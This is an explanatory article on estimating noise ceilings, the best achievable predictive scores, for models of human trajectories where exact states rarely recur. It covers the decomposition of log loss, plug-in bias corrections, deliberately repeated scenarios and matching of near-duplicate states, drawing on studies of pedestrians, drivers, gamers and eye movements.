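# Noise ceilings for human trajectories in which exact states rarely recur

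## What a noise ceiling is and why trajectories rarely offer repeats

A noise ceiling is the best predictive score that any model could reach on a dataset, given a stated set of inputs. Researchers need one whenever they judge a model of human behaviour by its predictions, because people are inconsistent. Someone offered the same bet on two Mondays may take it once and refuse it once. A model with the same inputs for both Mondays cannot predict both choices correctly. Researchers therefore can't tell from the score alone whether 65% is poor or nearly as good as the data allow.

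The usual way to estimate a noise ceiling is to give people the same choice several times and count how often they answer the same way. This works well for bets but badly for drivers, pedestrians and video game players, who almost never face exactly the same situation twice.

### Trajectories, policies and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. A state is the situation at one moment. For someone crossing a simulated road, it consists of their position and the positions and speeds of the cars. An action is what the person does next, such as stepping left or waiting. A trajectory is the whole record of states and actions until the episode ends. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action that represents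 how much the person wants or dislikes it.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning, as *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines it, infers an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. Many versions assume that the probability of a person choosing an action rises exponentially with the total reward it leads to, and then search for the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, shows that economists estimate nearly the same model under the name dynamic discrete choice. It also points out that an optimal decision-maker in the textbook theory has one best action in each state and always takes it, yet recorded behaviour varies. Economists explain this variation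 by assuming that the person sees more than the analyst does, so a choice made for a definite reason can look random to the analyst. On that reading, the noise depends on the analyst's inputs as much as on the person.

For example, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, analysed 52 people crossing a simulated road, a task with five possible actions and 113 numbers describing each state. They fitted a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm and their own variant, in which the distance people look ahead changes with the state. On episodes not used for fitting, the standard algorithm's top prediction matched the person's action 54.9% of the time, and the variant's matched 64.7% of the time. On a highway overtaking task with 47 drivers, the figures were 62.9% and 71.8%.

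Researchers judge a reward by the actions it predicts mainly because nobody can check a person's reward directly. A researcher who simulates an agent writes its reward and can compare the estimate with the original, but a pedestrian's true reward is unknown. Behaviour doesn't determine the reward either. In an extreme case from Rawat and Rust, the reward for each action is set equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. That reward reproduces the behaviour perfectly but differs from the true one, so a wrong reward can pass a prediction test. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of how people choose routes and daily activities, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) therefore say that held-out trajectories can show only predictive performance for the people, network and actions in the data. To test whether a method has recovered the reward, they ask for interventions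 or data from a known reward. Most recorded behaviour comes with neither, so researchers rely on held-out prediction. They were already doing so in 2008, when Ziebart and colleagues modelled the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and, by Rawat and Rust's account, correctly predicted nearly 80% of the held-out paths.

### Splitting the loss in two

Accuracy counts only correct predictions, whereas log loss uses the probability the model gave to the action the person took. It is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all steps. It is measured in nats per step, and lower is better. A model that gave probability 1 to every action people took would score 0. A model that always split its probability evenly between two actions, one of which the person took, would score ln 2, or about 0.693.

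Expected log loss divides exactly into a part that belongs to the people and a part that belongs to the model. Write c for the context, meaning everything the model receives before it predicts: the state, and possibly the history, the person's identity or their skill. Let p(a|c) be the true probability that people in context c take action a, and q(a|c) the probability that the model gives. The model's expected log loss in that context is −Σ p(a|c) ln q(a|c), summed over actions. Adding and subtracting Σ p(a|c) ln p(a|c) gives

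−Σ p(a|c) ln q(a|c) = −Σ p(a|c) ln p(a|c) + Σ p(a|c) ln [p(a|c) / q(a|c)]

Now average over contexts, weighting each by how often it occurs:

expected log loss = conditional entropy + average Kullback–Leibler divergence

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the context is known. It does not depend on the model's probabilities, q, so better modelling of the same inputs cannot reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human ones. It is never negative and is zero only when the two agree on every action, so the lowest log loss any model can reach is the conditional entropy. Because lower log loss means a better fit, lower conditional entropy means a higher noise ceiling.

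Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, proves this for forecasting in general and defines the bound relative to a declared information set, so changing the inputs changes the bound. The algebra is routine. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) includes it in an appendix of standard identities and notes that when two models predict the same target with the same weights on contexts, the entropy term cancels from the difference between their losses. Ranking two models on one dataset therefore doesn't require a ceiling, but a ceiling is needed to judge how much room for improvement is left, or whether 64.7% on pedestrians is a better result than 71.8% on drivers.

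Top-1 accuracy, the share of steps on which the model's best guess is right, has its own ceiling. In a given context c, a model does best by guessing the most common action, which is right with probability max p(a|c). The accuracy ceiling is the average of this maximum over contexts. A model can reach it even with badly wrong probabilities, as long as it ranks the most common action first in each context.

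### One choice, ten showings

Suppose a person sees the same choice between A and B ten times and picks A eight times. The plug-in estimate treats the observed frequency, 0.8, as the true probability of picking A. The highest expected accuracy is then 0.8, achieved by always predicting A. The estimated entropy is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or about 0.50 nats.

Experiments on real people follow the same plan but show each item fewer times. Sifar and Srivastava (2020), in *Limits on Predictability of Risky Choice Behavior*, asked 58 people to choose between safe and risky options in 60 problems, 30 a week. Half of the first week's problems were repeated one week later and the other half two weeks later. They then used people's second answers to predict their first ones. Across problems, the share of people choosing the risky option the first time correlated with the share choosing it the second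 time at 0.78 after one week and 0.67 after two. Individuals' agreement with their own earlier answers was only 0.25 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sifar and Srivastava proposed this self-consistency as an upper bound on what realistic models could achieve. They were puzzled by the correlations of 0.85 to 0.95 reported for models in earlier prediction tournaments, which used other data, and suspected overfitting.

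Self-consistency is too low a bound, though, because a person's second answer is also noisy. For the person who picks A eight times in ten, one answer predicts another correctly with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while a model that always predicts A is right with probability 0.8. Correlations behave similarly. If both rounds are equally noisy measurements of the same underlying shares, a perfect model would correlate with either round at the square root of the correlation between rounds. This raises the bound from 0.78 to 0.88 and from 0.67 to 0.82. The lower tournament scores then look unremarkable, although the highest ones still stand out.

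### Scoring a model between baseline and ceiling

With a ceiling in hand, a model's loss can go on a scale that means the same thing from one dataset to another:

score = (baseline loss − model loss) / (baseline loss − ceiling loss)

The baseline is some deliberately simple predictor, such as an even guess. A model no better than the baseline scores 0 and a model at the ceiling scores 1. For the person who picks A eight times in ten, with a coin toss as the baseline:

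| Probability the model gives to A | Top-1 accuracy | Log loss (nats) | Score on log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (coin toss) | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.526 | 0.87 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.929 | −1.22 |

The last three models have the same accuracy. Log loss separates them, and puts the overconfident one well below the coin.

Economists call this score completeness, a name from *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019). The published version, *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022), describes it as the fraction of predictable variation that a model captures. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the ceiling with a lookup table that has one row for each distinct input. Each row holds the best constant prediction from the training data, which is the average answer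 under squared error and the most frequent action when the loss counts mistakes. The table's error on held-out data approximates the error that no model can avoid.

Their lottery example shows what the ceiling adds. The data are 8,906 valuations of 50 lotteries by 179 students. Predicting that people value a lottery at its average payout gives a squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, a standard account of how people distort odds and payoffs, reduces this to 67.38, and the lookup table reduces it to 65.58. Prospect theory therefore removes 36.43 of the 38.23 that can be removed, which makes it 95% complete. In a second example, people played simple two-player games for the first time, choosing among three moves. In one set of 359 games, random guessing was wrong 66% of the time, a leading model of strategic thinking 49% and the table 41%. The accuracy ceiling there is about 59%,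 and the model is 68% complete.

A completeness figure still depends on the analyst's choice of scoring rule, baseline, ceiling and parameter values. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) keeps the same scale but takes each theory's parameters from earlier literature instead of fitting them to the data at hand. Prospect theory then keeps 66% of its fitted completeness, while a rival theory, disappointment aversion, keeps 3%.

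The ceiling is the hardest of these to get right, and because it is in the denominator, any error in it distorts the score. For the model in the table that gives A a probability of 0.70, a faulty method that puts the entropy at 0.35 nats instead of 0.50 makes the ceiling too high and lowers the score from 0.87 to 0.49. A method that puts the entropy at 0.60 makes the ceiling too low and raises the score to 1.79, which no model can truly achieve. The pedestrian score is also sensitive to the ceiling. Against a baseline of guessing evenly among five actions, 64.7% accuracy scores 0.89 if the ceiling is 70%, which would suggest to a researcher that the model has little room to improve, and 0.60 if the ceiling is 95%, which would suggest that it has much more.

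### Why trajectories break the method

Fudenberg and colleagues could fill their table because every lottery had close to 180 answers. Trajectories instead divide people among a growing number of paths. If 21 players start from the same point and choose evenly among three moves at every step, each path holds an average of seven players after one step and 2.3 after two. After three steps there are 27 paths and only 0.78 players per path. After ten steps there are 59,049 paths, and it would take about 590,000 players to average ten per path.

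Real people don't choose evenly, so their paths separate more slowly, but they still separate. Suppose every step were a choice between two options and 80% of people picked the same one. Two players would still be on the same path after ten steps with a probability of 0.68¹⁰, or about 0.02, and a player in a group of 21 would share the path with an average of 0.4 others. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people learning unfamiliar video games, including one group of 21. The researchers called the usual ceiling intractable on their data because nearly all the players' action sequences had become unique within 10 to 15 steps. Most positions in real chess games also occur only once, according to Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess*.

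Plug-in estimates are badly wrong on such data. If a context occurs only once, the observed action gets a probability of 1, and the estimated entropy is 0. In a dataset made up entirely of unique contexts, human behaviour therefore looks perfectly predictable, and the estimated ceiling is as high as it can be. Two visits per context help only a little. If someone decides by tossing a fair coin, their two actions match half the time, so the plug-in entropy averages 0.35 nats across pairs, when the true value is 0.69. Testing on held-out data removes this false predictability but doesn't provide a usable estimate, because a table of observed frequencies has no row for a new context. Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledge this problem and, where inputs are continuous and few observations share a row, advise using methods that assume nearby inputs have related outcomes.

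Whether a situation has recurred also depends on what has to be the same. The loosest requirement is that the state recurs, however the person got there. States recur more often than paths do because routes merge. On an empty grid, for example, up then right ends in the same square as right then up. If the order of the three moves never mattered, ten steps would lead to only 66 different end states, compared with 59,049 paths. But routes merge like this only when the description is coarse and the surroundings don't change. If the scene includes cars with continuous positions and speeds, a description of 113 numbers will hardly ever match another one exactly.

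Requiring the state and its history to recur together is much stricter than requiring the state alone to recur, and the difference matters whenever people learn, remember or follow a plan. Botos and colleagues point out that a player who tries the same level again is not repeating the earlier attempt, because the player now knows more about the game. Pooling the two visits counts learning as noise. This is correct for a predictor that receives only the current state, but it makes the ceiling too low for one that also receives the history.

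Behavioural experiments also often repeat a whole scenario by giving many people the same map or the same traffic. In the study by Kim and colleagues, all the pedestrians shared 40 map seeds, the numbers from which the simulator generates its maps, and all the drivers shared 22 traffic scenarios. A shared scenario guarantees a shared context only at the start, because two people's trajectories diverge from the first action on which they differ. The repeats also come from different people, so lasting differences between individuals count as noise unless the predictor receives the person's identity. Kim and colleagues held out complete maps and scenarios for testing, 8 of the 40 and 4 of the 22. This is a sensible test of generalisation, but it means that a lookup table built from the training episodes could offer little or nothing for the test episodes.

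Researchers can approach the ceiling for trajectories in four ways. They can create repeats by sending people back into the same scenario. They can search existing records for near-duplicates, which are decisions whose contexts differ slightly but count as the same under some similarity rule. They can train a flexible predictor, usually a neural network with no reward or theory built in, and use its held-out score as the benchmark, which requires no matching. Or they can reject the idea of a single ceiling, on the view that the best achievable fit depends on whether the predictor receives the state alone or also the history, the person's identity and their skill.

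## The case for deliberately repeating scenarios

A single recorded decision isn't enough to tell how predictable a person was. Suppose a driver brakes at a junction and the same traffic never recurs there. The record is consistent with a driver who would brake there every time and with one who could as easily have driven on. Collecting more one-off decisions doesn't resolve this, because any dataset in which no context recurs is consistent with perfect predictability. With such data, researchers can rule out perfect predictability only by assuming something about unrecorded contexts, usually that people behave alike in similar situations. Near-duplicates and flexible predictors both depend on such an assumption.

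When two independent decisions in the same context differ, no model that receives only that context could have predicted both, and the rate at which such decisions differ measures the noise directly. "Independent" means that the first decision did not influence the second. On this view, anyone who wants a noise ceiling for trajectories should plan the repeats before collecting data, because unplanned ones hardly ever occur.

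### How fast players separate

Botos and colleagues wanted a noise ceiling for brain recordings from video game play, which is the best score any model could reach when predicting a player's brain activity. The standard method compares responses to identical stimuli, but their players did not see identical stimuli for long. The team measured how fast the repeats disappeared and called the ceiling intractable for their data.

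The players' actions were arranged in a prefix trie, a tree in which players share a branch until they press different buttons. A player's isolation depth is the number of steps before nobody else is on the same branch. On the first level of Bait, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key and a door, the median isolation depth was 4 steps, and 14 of 21 players were alone by step 5.

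Button presses are an imperfect guide to states. Different routes can lead to the same square, so states recur more often than the trie suggests. The trie can also overstate how often states recur. In Zelda, another of the games, enemies move at random, so two players can press the same buttons and face different scenes. For brain recordings, the sequence itself matters because it determines what the player saw along the way. A researcher who wants to predict the next move from the current state would have to count recurring states instead.

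Botos and colleagues suggest several changes for future experiments. Players who have mastered a level, for instance by winning it several times in a row, would replay it a set number of times. Players would also watch recordings of finished games, which provides repeated stimuli for brain scans but produces no actions to predict. Finally, levels would consist of long corridors, where walking forward is the only sensible move, joined by junctions where players face a real choice.

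When people replay a level they have already mastered, they have little left to learn, so the remaining variation is mainly inconsistency in carrying out a known plan. The resulting ceiling applies to practised play, whereas the original recordings show people discovering the rules. Replays of the same level also diverge from one another. People in the study took a median of 32 steps to win a level again. If a practised player takes the usual action 95% of the time and one alternative otherwise, two replays match at any given step with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and at all 32 steps with probability 0.905³², or about 0.04.

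Corridors solve that problem by bringing everyone back to the same few decision points, but they can make a poor model look good. Suppose players reach a junction every ten steps, 80% of them turn left there, and everyone walks straight between junctions. The accuracy ceiling over all steps is 98%. A model that predicts walking straight between junctions and picks one of two directions at random at each junction still scores 95%. At the junctions alone, the ceiling is 80% and the same model scores 50%, so studies using this design should report accuracy at junctions separately.

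### Starting people in the middle

A simulator can save its complete state at any moment and load it again, so step 40 is as easy to repeat as step 1. A researcher would record ordinary play and store a set of moments from the recordings. In a later session, a participant watches the few seconds before one of these moments, then takes control. The researcher notes the first action, which is the only one that counts as a repeat, then ends the episode and loads another moment. Each moment appears several times, in shuffled order.

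*The Garden of Forking Paths* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) came close to this design. The researchers rebuilt seven real outdoor scenes in a driving simulator, using video footage to reproduce how pedestrians and cars had moved. An annotator watched the first five seconds, then took over one pedestrian and steered it to a destination. Ten annotators produced 750 trajectories for 127 pedestrians, an average of 5.9 per pedestrian. Everyone who steered a given pedestrian continued from the same past, and the surrounding people and cars moved as they had in the original video, whatever the annotator did.

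Liang and colleagues collected their data to test models that predict several possible futures. The data would not give a noise ceiling for where people go, because the researchers assigned the destinations, about three per pedestrian. The share of trajectories heading for a car or a doorway therefore reflects the assignment rather than anyone's preference. Annotators with the same destination could still differ in route and pace, but 5.9 trajectories spread over three destinations leave only about two per destination to compare. The researchers also kept only attempts that reached the destination within 10.4 seconds without a collision. Discarding the rest makes people look more consistent than they were and would inflate a ceiling.

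Scenes are easier to repeat in eye-movement studies, since the researcher only has to show the same picture again. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Goal-directed Human Attention Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had ten people look for objects such as forks and cars in 6,202 images, and recorded about 300,000 fixations, the points where the eyes come to rest. The sequence of fixations on one image, called a scanpath, is a trajectory because each fixation changes what the person has seen and so affects the next. The researchers fitted a reward function to the searches where the target was present, and compared the resulting scanpaths with human ones by aligning them as strings of locations.

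On this measure, their inverse reinforcement learning model scored 0.422 and a behavioural cloning network with the same inputs scored 0.409. A human scanpath for the same kind of target on a different image scored 0.295. One person's scanpath scored 0.490 as a prediction of another person's on the same image. If 0.490 were the ceiling and 0.295 the baseline, the inverse reinforcement learning model would have covered 65% of the gap.

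But 0.490 isn't a true ceiling, which a model could beat only by luck. *Cost-Efficient Multi-Scale Fovea for Semantic-Based Visual Search Attention* (2026) computes human consistency on the same image collection by averaging over all pairs of people, and its results table marks any models that beat that average.

### From agreement to a ceiling

The reason lies in what agreement measures. Take one context in which people choose action a with probability p(a). Two independent decisions match with probability

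A = Σ p(a)²

while the best possible accuracy is M = max p(a). A model that reproduced human behaviour exactly, by sampling each action with its true probability, would match a person only at the rate A. Yang and colleagues scored their models by sampling ten scanpaths per image. A perfect imitator would therefore have scored about 0.490, and a model that always produced the most typical scanpath could have scored more.

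A and M constrain each other. No p(a) exceeds M, so Σ p(a)² is at most M Σ p(a), which equals M. The sum also includes M² as one of its terms, so it is at least M². Together these give

A ≤ M ≤ √A

With two actions the relation is exact. If the more common one has probability M, then A = M² + (1 − M)², and solving for M gives

M = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

An agreement of 0.68 therefore implies a best accuracy of 0.80, as it should for the person who picks A eight times in ten.

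Psychologists who study perception have long collected the necessary data by showing people every stimulus twice. *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?*, which applies this method to word recognition, describes participants responding to all the items once and then again, often in a different order. In *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, each block of 100 trials consisted of 50 stimuli followed by the same 50 reshuffled. Some researchers use people's agreement with themselves across the two passes as the ceiling. *Modeling second-order boundary perception* did this with five observers tested twice on 1,000 stimuli. For two of its three types of model, agreement with the observer differed from the observer's self-agreement by a median of about 0.02 or less. Even a model that close may still have room to improve. If self-agreement were 0.80, the best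 possible accuracy on a two-choice task could be as high as 0.89.

The ceiling could also be as low as 0.80, because the exact formula holds only within a single context. Researchers usually have only two decisions per context, so they pool the matches over all contexts and apply the formula to the average, which overstates the ceiling. Suppose everyone always makes the same choice in half the contexts and tosses a fair coin in the other half. Agreement is 1 in the first half and 0.5 in the second, so pooled agreement is 0.75, and the formula gives a ceiling of 0.85. The true accuracy ceiling is the average of 1 and 0.5, which is 0.75.

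The error is always in this direction because the formula rises steeply when agreement is near 0.5 and flattens as it approaches 1, so applying it to an average gives a larger number than averaging its results. The two are equal only when every context is equally noisy. *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching* therefore treats A and the formula's result as the lower and upper ends of a range for the best agreement between a model and a person. For trajectories, the true value may well be near the lower end, since long stretches of obvious moves alternate with a few hard decisions.

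Agreement, A, also sets a lower bound on log loss. For any set of probabilities, −ln A is no larger than the entropy, and this still holds after pooling. A pooled agreement of 0.75 means no model can achieve an average log loss below 0.29 nats. In the example, the true conditional entropy is 0.35 nats, so the bound is valid but a little low.

All of these figures carry sampling error. With 50 repeated pairs and an observed agreement of 0.68, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.81. The two-choice formula converts these limits into best accuracies of 0.66 and 0.89, too wide a range for most model comparisons to be meaningful. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) addresses the same problem for a measure of agreement, based on Cohen's kappa, that researchers use to compare people with image classifiers.

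### Correcting for too few repeats

More showings of each context let a researcher estimate its action probabilities directly, but the plug-in estimate of entropy is too low on average. To see by how much, let N be the number of decisions in one context and write the observed frequency of an action as p + δ, where p is the true probability and δ is chance error. The error averages zero and has variance p(1 − p)/N. Expanding the action's contribution to the entropy around p gives

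−(p + δ) ln(p + δ) ≈ −p ln p − (1 + ln p) δ − δ²/(2p)

On average the middle term vanishes and the last one becomes −(1 − p)/(2N). Summing over K possible actions gives

average plug-in entropy ≈ true entropy − (K − 1)/(2N)

The Miller–Madow correction adds back the missing amount, using the number of different actions people took in place of the unknown K. With ten showings, it adds 0.05 nats for two actions and up to 0.20 nats for the five actions of the road-crossing task. The researcher would need 40 showings of the road-crossing task to bring the bias down to 0.05 nats.

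Adding contexts does not reduce this bias, because the error is in the same direction in every context. The correction also fails when repeats are very scarce. With two tosses of a fair coin, the corrected estimate averages 0.47 nats, while the true value is 0.69. With one toss, only one outcome has occurred, so the correction is zero and the estimated entropy stays at zero.

Plug-in accuracy has a similar problem. Among ten tosses of a fair coin, the more frequent side comes up 62% of the time on average, although nobody can predict the next toss with more than 50% accuracy. A researcher can avoid this by predicting each decision from the other nine. This leave-one-out estimate has the opposite bias, because nine decisions are not enough to determine the true probabilities exactly. The table shows each method's average result over many experiments with ten showings. For log loss, the leave-one-out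 forecast adds one to each action's count so that no action gets zero probability.

| Method | Accuracy, 80/20 choice | Log loss, 80/20 choice | Accuracy, 50/50 choice | Log loss, 50/50 choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ceiling | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| Plug-in | 0.801 | 0.443 | 0.623 | 0.640 |
| Miller–Madow | – | 0.488 | – | 0.690 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.788 | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.735 |

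On average, the plug-in estimate of the ceiling is too high and the leave-one-out estimate is either too low or correct, so together they bracket the true value. A wide gap between them suggests that the experiment needs more showings.

### Predicting each person from the others

When the repeats come from different people, the researcher can leave out one person at a time instead of one decision. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, showed 30 people 820 images, most of them designed to make two image-recognition models disagree, and asked how likely it was that each image contained each digit. For a lower bound on the ceiling, they correlated each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. For an upper bound, they searched for the single set of ratings that had the highest average correlation with the 30 people's ratings. No model that makes the same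 predictions for everyone can exceed this upper bound on those data.

All nine of their models fell significantly short of the lower bound. A deflated ceiling is most useful in this case, because any model below it has room to improve, whereas a model above it may or may not.

Leave-one-person-out estimates are low partly because the average of the others is itself noisy. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) calculates the size of this effect for correlations with brain recordings. If everyone has the same underlying response and half the variance in each recording is noise, a perfect model would have a correlation of 0.71 with one recording. The leave-one-out estimate is 0.50 with two people and 0.67 with ten, and approaches 0.71 as the group grows.

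If people's underlying responses differ, the estimate levels off below the ceiling however many people take part. Including the person in the average doesn't reliably fix this. When people are similar, it usually gives a value that is too high, which can serve as an upper bound. When they are dissimilar, the value fell below the true ceiling in simulations once the group reached about eight. Maier and colleagues therefore recommend that, whenever only a lower bound is available, a model's score be reported as a range from the raw score to the raw score divided by the bound, with a maximum of 1. A model that correlates at 0.45 against a lower bound of 0.60 would have a reported range of 0.45 to 0.75.

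Their formulas are for correlations, but the same reasoning holds for choices. Differences between people make the ceiling too low only for a model that predicts each person separately.

Yang and colleagues tested how much differences between people mattered in visual search. For each of their ten participants, they trained one model on the other nine people and another on that person alone, and found no significant difference in how well the two predicted searches of new images. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because the personal model had roughly a ninth as much data, and training on the same person may have made up for the shortage.

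### Memory, artificial moments and cost

The most serious objection to repeats is that a participant who recognises a scene may repeat an earlier answer to be consistent, so the two decisions are no longer independent. Sifar and Srivastava aimed to control for this effect in their repeated gambles. If it happens on a quarter of the repeats and true agreement is 0.68, observed agreement rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.68 = 0.76, and the two-choice formula gives a ceiling of 0.86 instead of 0.80. Maier and colleagues describe the same problem in brain recordings, where noise shared by two trials counts as signal and inflates every estimator.

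Practice usually has the opposite effect. A driver who skidded the first time will brake earlier the second time, which looks like inconsistency and lowers the ceiling. Familiarity alone may have this effect, since Maier and colleagues note that the brain can respond differently to a stimulus when it is new than when it appears again later. The two errors could cancel, but a researcher has no reason to expect that they will.

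Experimenters can limit both by shuffling the repeats among many other scenes and ending each episode before the participant learns how it turned out. They can also leave a long gap between showings, but if agreement then falls, the cause may be either fading memory or a real change in preferences. The cleanest solution is to show each scene once to each of many people. Nobody then has an earlier showing to remember, but the estimate includes differences between people. A researcher can run both the repeated and the single-showing versions and compare them.

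Critics can also object that a restored moment is artificial. Someone who has driven for ten minutes has a plan, a sense of the car and perhaps some impatience with the lorry ahead, and a participant who takes over at minute ten has none of these. Annotators in the Forking Paths study had no errand of their own, which is presumably why they needed a destination. Showing participants the preceding seconds helps them judge speed and position but doesn't give them a purpose. Restoring people to moments from their own recordings helps more, and it lets researchers check whether the restart changed behaviour. If it didn't, the originally recorded action should match the restarted actions as often as they match one another. If it matches them less often, the experiment is measuring a different situation from the one in the data. Even when the check succeeds, the ceiling applies only to the moments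 the researcher chose, and the rest of the trajectory may be easier or harder to predict.

Repeating scenarios need not take much of participants' time, because a researcher can repeat only a sample of moments and compare the model's score on them with the ceiling there. Showing 200 moments ten times each requires 2,000 decisions, which take a little over eight hours at 15 seconds per decision. With five possible actions, each moment might need forty showings, which would take about 33 hours. Yang and colleagues had ten people each attend six sessions of about two hours, for a total of about 120 hours. Building the scenes can be harder than finding participants. Liang and colleagues left out two of the nine scenes in their source videos because they were too cluttered to reconstruct.

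Researchers usually can't repeat the scenarios in an existing dataset. Nobody can return Pittsburgh's taxi drivers to the same corner with the same passenger and the same traffic. A researcher could recruit new drivers and put them in a simulator, but the resulting noise ceiling would apply only to driving in the simulator.

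## The case for matching naturally occurring similar states

The records of a large taxi fleet may already contain many moments at the same junction, with similar gaps between cars and destinations in roughly the same direction. A researcher can treat these moments as near-duplicates, compare what the drivers did in each, and estimate the noise without running an experiment.

The drivers had real passengers and errands, so their choices are the ones a model has to predict. No experimenter showed them a scene twice, so they had no reason to repeat an earlier answer just to be consistent. Matching also works on old data collected for another purpose.

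Matched states are not identical, so people may act differently in them without being inconsistent. For example, one driver may have gone and another waited because the second gap was slightly shorter. Supporters of matching can reply that this error biases the estimate in a known direction and has a simple mathematical form, so a researcher can measure and remove it.

### What an imperfect match adds

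For a continuous action such as a steering angle, write the action in context x as y = m(x) + ε. Here m(x) is the average action in that context and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Take a second decision, y′, from a similar context x′, with independent noise ε′. Then

y − y′ = [m(x) − m(x′)] + [ε − ε′]

Squaring this and averaging over the noise removes the cross term, because the noise averages zero. What remains is [m(x) − m(x′)]² + 2σ², and halving it gives

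½ E(y − y′)² = σ² + ½ [m(x) − m(x′)]²

If two contexts are identical, half the expected squared difference between their outcomes is the noise variance. *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (Gottschling, Gawlikowski and Caprio, 2026) uses this identity to connect disagreement among outcomes with the lowest squared error any predictor can reach. If the contexts differ, the estimate also includes half the squared difference between their mean outcomes, which inflates it. For example, steering noise with a standard deviation of 2 degrees has a variance of 4, but if the average steering angles in two matched contexts are 1 degree apart, the estimate is 4.5.

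For discrete actions, let p(a) and p′(a) be the action probabilities in the two contexts. Two independent decisions differ with probability 1 − Σ p(a)p′(a). Expanding Σ [p(a) − p′(a)]² and rearranging gives

1 − Σ p(a)p′(a) = ½ [1 − Σ p(a)²] + ½ [1 − Σ p′(a)²] + ½ Σ [p(a) − p′(a)]²

The first two terms average the two contexts' self-disagreement, which is the chance that two independent decisions in the same context differ. The last term is half the squared distance between the contexts' action probabilities. Suppose 80% of drivers go in one context and 60% go in the other. Self-disagreement is 0.32 in the first and 0.48 in the second, which averages 0.40. Decisions matched across the two contexts differ with probability 0.44, and the extra 0.04 comes from the mismatch between the contexts.

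The extra term is a square, so it can't be negative. Imperfect matching of independent decisions therefore overstates the noise and understates the ceiling on average. Even poor matches have some use, because the expected rate at which independent near-duplicates agree can't exceed the accuracy ceiling for the contexts compared. A model that scores below that rate has room to improve.

Matching requires the paired decisions to be independent, but the most similar contexts in a dataset are usually consecutive moments in one trajectory. A driver who is braking now will almost certainly be braking a tenth of a second later, because both moments belong to the same decision. If the noise at the two moments has a correlation of 0.9, half the squared difference between the actions captures only a tenth of the noise variance, and the estimated ceiling is far too high. Researchers should therefore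 match moments from different trajectories, or from parts of the same trajectory that are far apart in time.

### Extrapolating to a perfect match

The mismatch term disappears as the matched contexts become identical, so a researcher can estimate the noise from how disagreement changes as matches get closer. The researcher chooses a similarity rule and uses it to measure the distance between contexts in many pairs drawn from different trajectories. The researcher then sorts the pairs into bins by distance and plots how often the two actions differ in each bin. Extending a curve through these points to distance zero gives an estimate of how often two decisions in the same context would differ.

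The shape of the curve matters a lot. If action probabilities change smoothly with the context, a small change in context shifts them in proportion to its size, so the mismatch term grows with the square of the distance. Suppose people choose between two actions, every context is equally noisy, and the closest available pairs are 0.2 apart. Suppose also that actions differ 36% of the time in those pairs and 41% of the time in pairs 0.3 apart.

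| Method | Disagreement at distance zero | Accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| No extrapolation, closest pairs only | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Straight line against squared distance | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Straight line against distance | 0.26 | 0.85 |

If behaviour is smooth, 0.80 is correct and the last row overstates the ceiling. But people may instead act on thresholds. For example, every driver might go when the gap exceeds four seconds and wait otherwise, apart from a few random lapses. Two nearby contexts then have the same action probabilities unless the threshold falls between them, and the chance of that grows in proportion to the distance between them. In that case the last row is correct. Two bins aren't enough to distinguish smooth behaviour from thresholds, so a researcher needs many pairs at short distances, where the two kinds of behaviour produce curves with different shapes.

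The Gamma test does the same thing for continuous actions. *The Gamma Test* (Evans, 2002) presents it as a way to estimate noise when the underlying model is smooth but unknown. For every decision, the researcher finds the nearest neighbours, perhaps the first ten, and ranks them by distance. For each rank, the researcher averages the squared distance to the neighbour and half the squared difference in action, which gives ten points. The researcher then fits a straight line through the points, and its height at distance zero is the estimated noise variance. Dividing this by the total variance of the actions gives the share of variance that no smooth model can explain.

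Statisticians have long estimated noise from differences between neighbouring observations. *Optimal-k difference sequence in nonparametric regression* (2022) contrasts this with the classical approach, in which the researcher first fits a curve and then measures what is left over. Subtracting neighbouring observations cancels most of the curve without fitting it. According to *Variance estimation in nonparametric regression via the difference sequence method* (2007), the resulting estimate typically depends little on the shape of the curve. This is a large part of the appeal of matching for human behaviour, since the researcher can hope to estimate the noise without first having a good model of what people do.

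### Testing a model against near-replicates

Engineers and statisticians also use repeated observations to test whether a model fits. The classical lack-of-fit test splits a model's squared error into two parts. Pure error is the variation among observations with identical inputs, which no model can remove. The rest is lack of fit. The test statistic, F, is the lack of fit per degree of freedom divided by the pure error per degree of freedom, and values well above 1 are evidence against the model.

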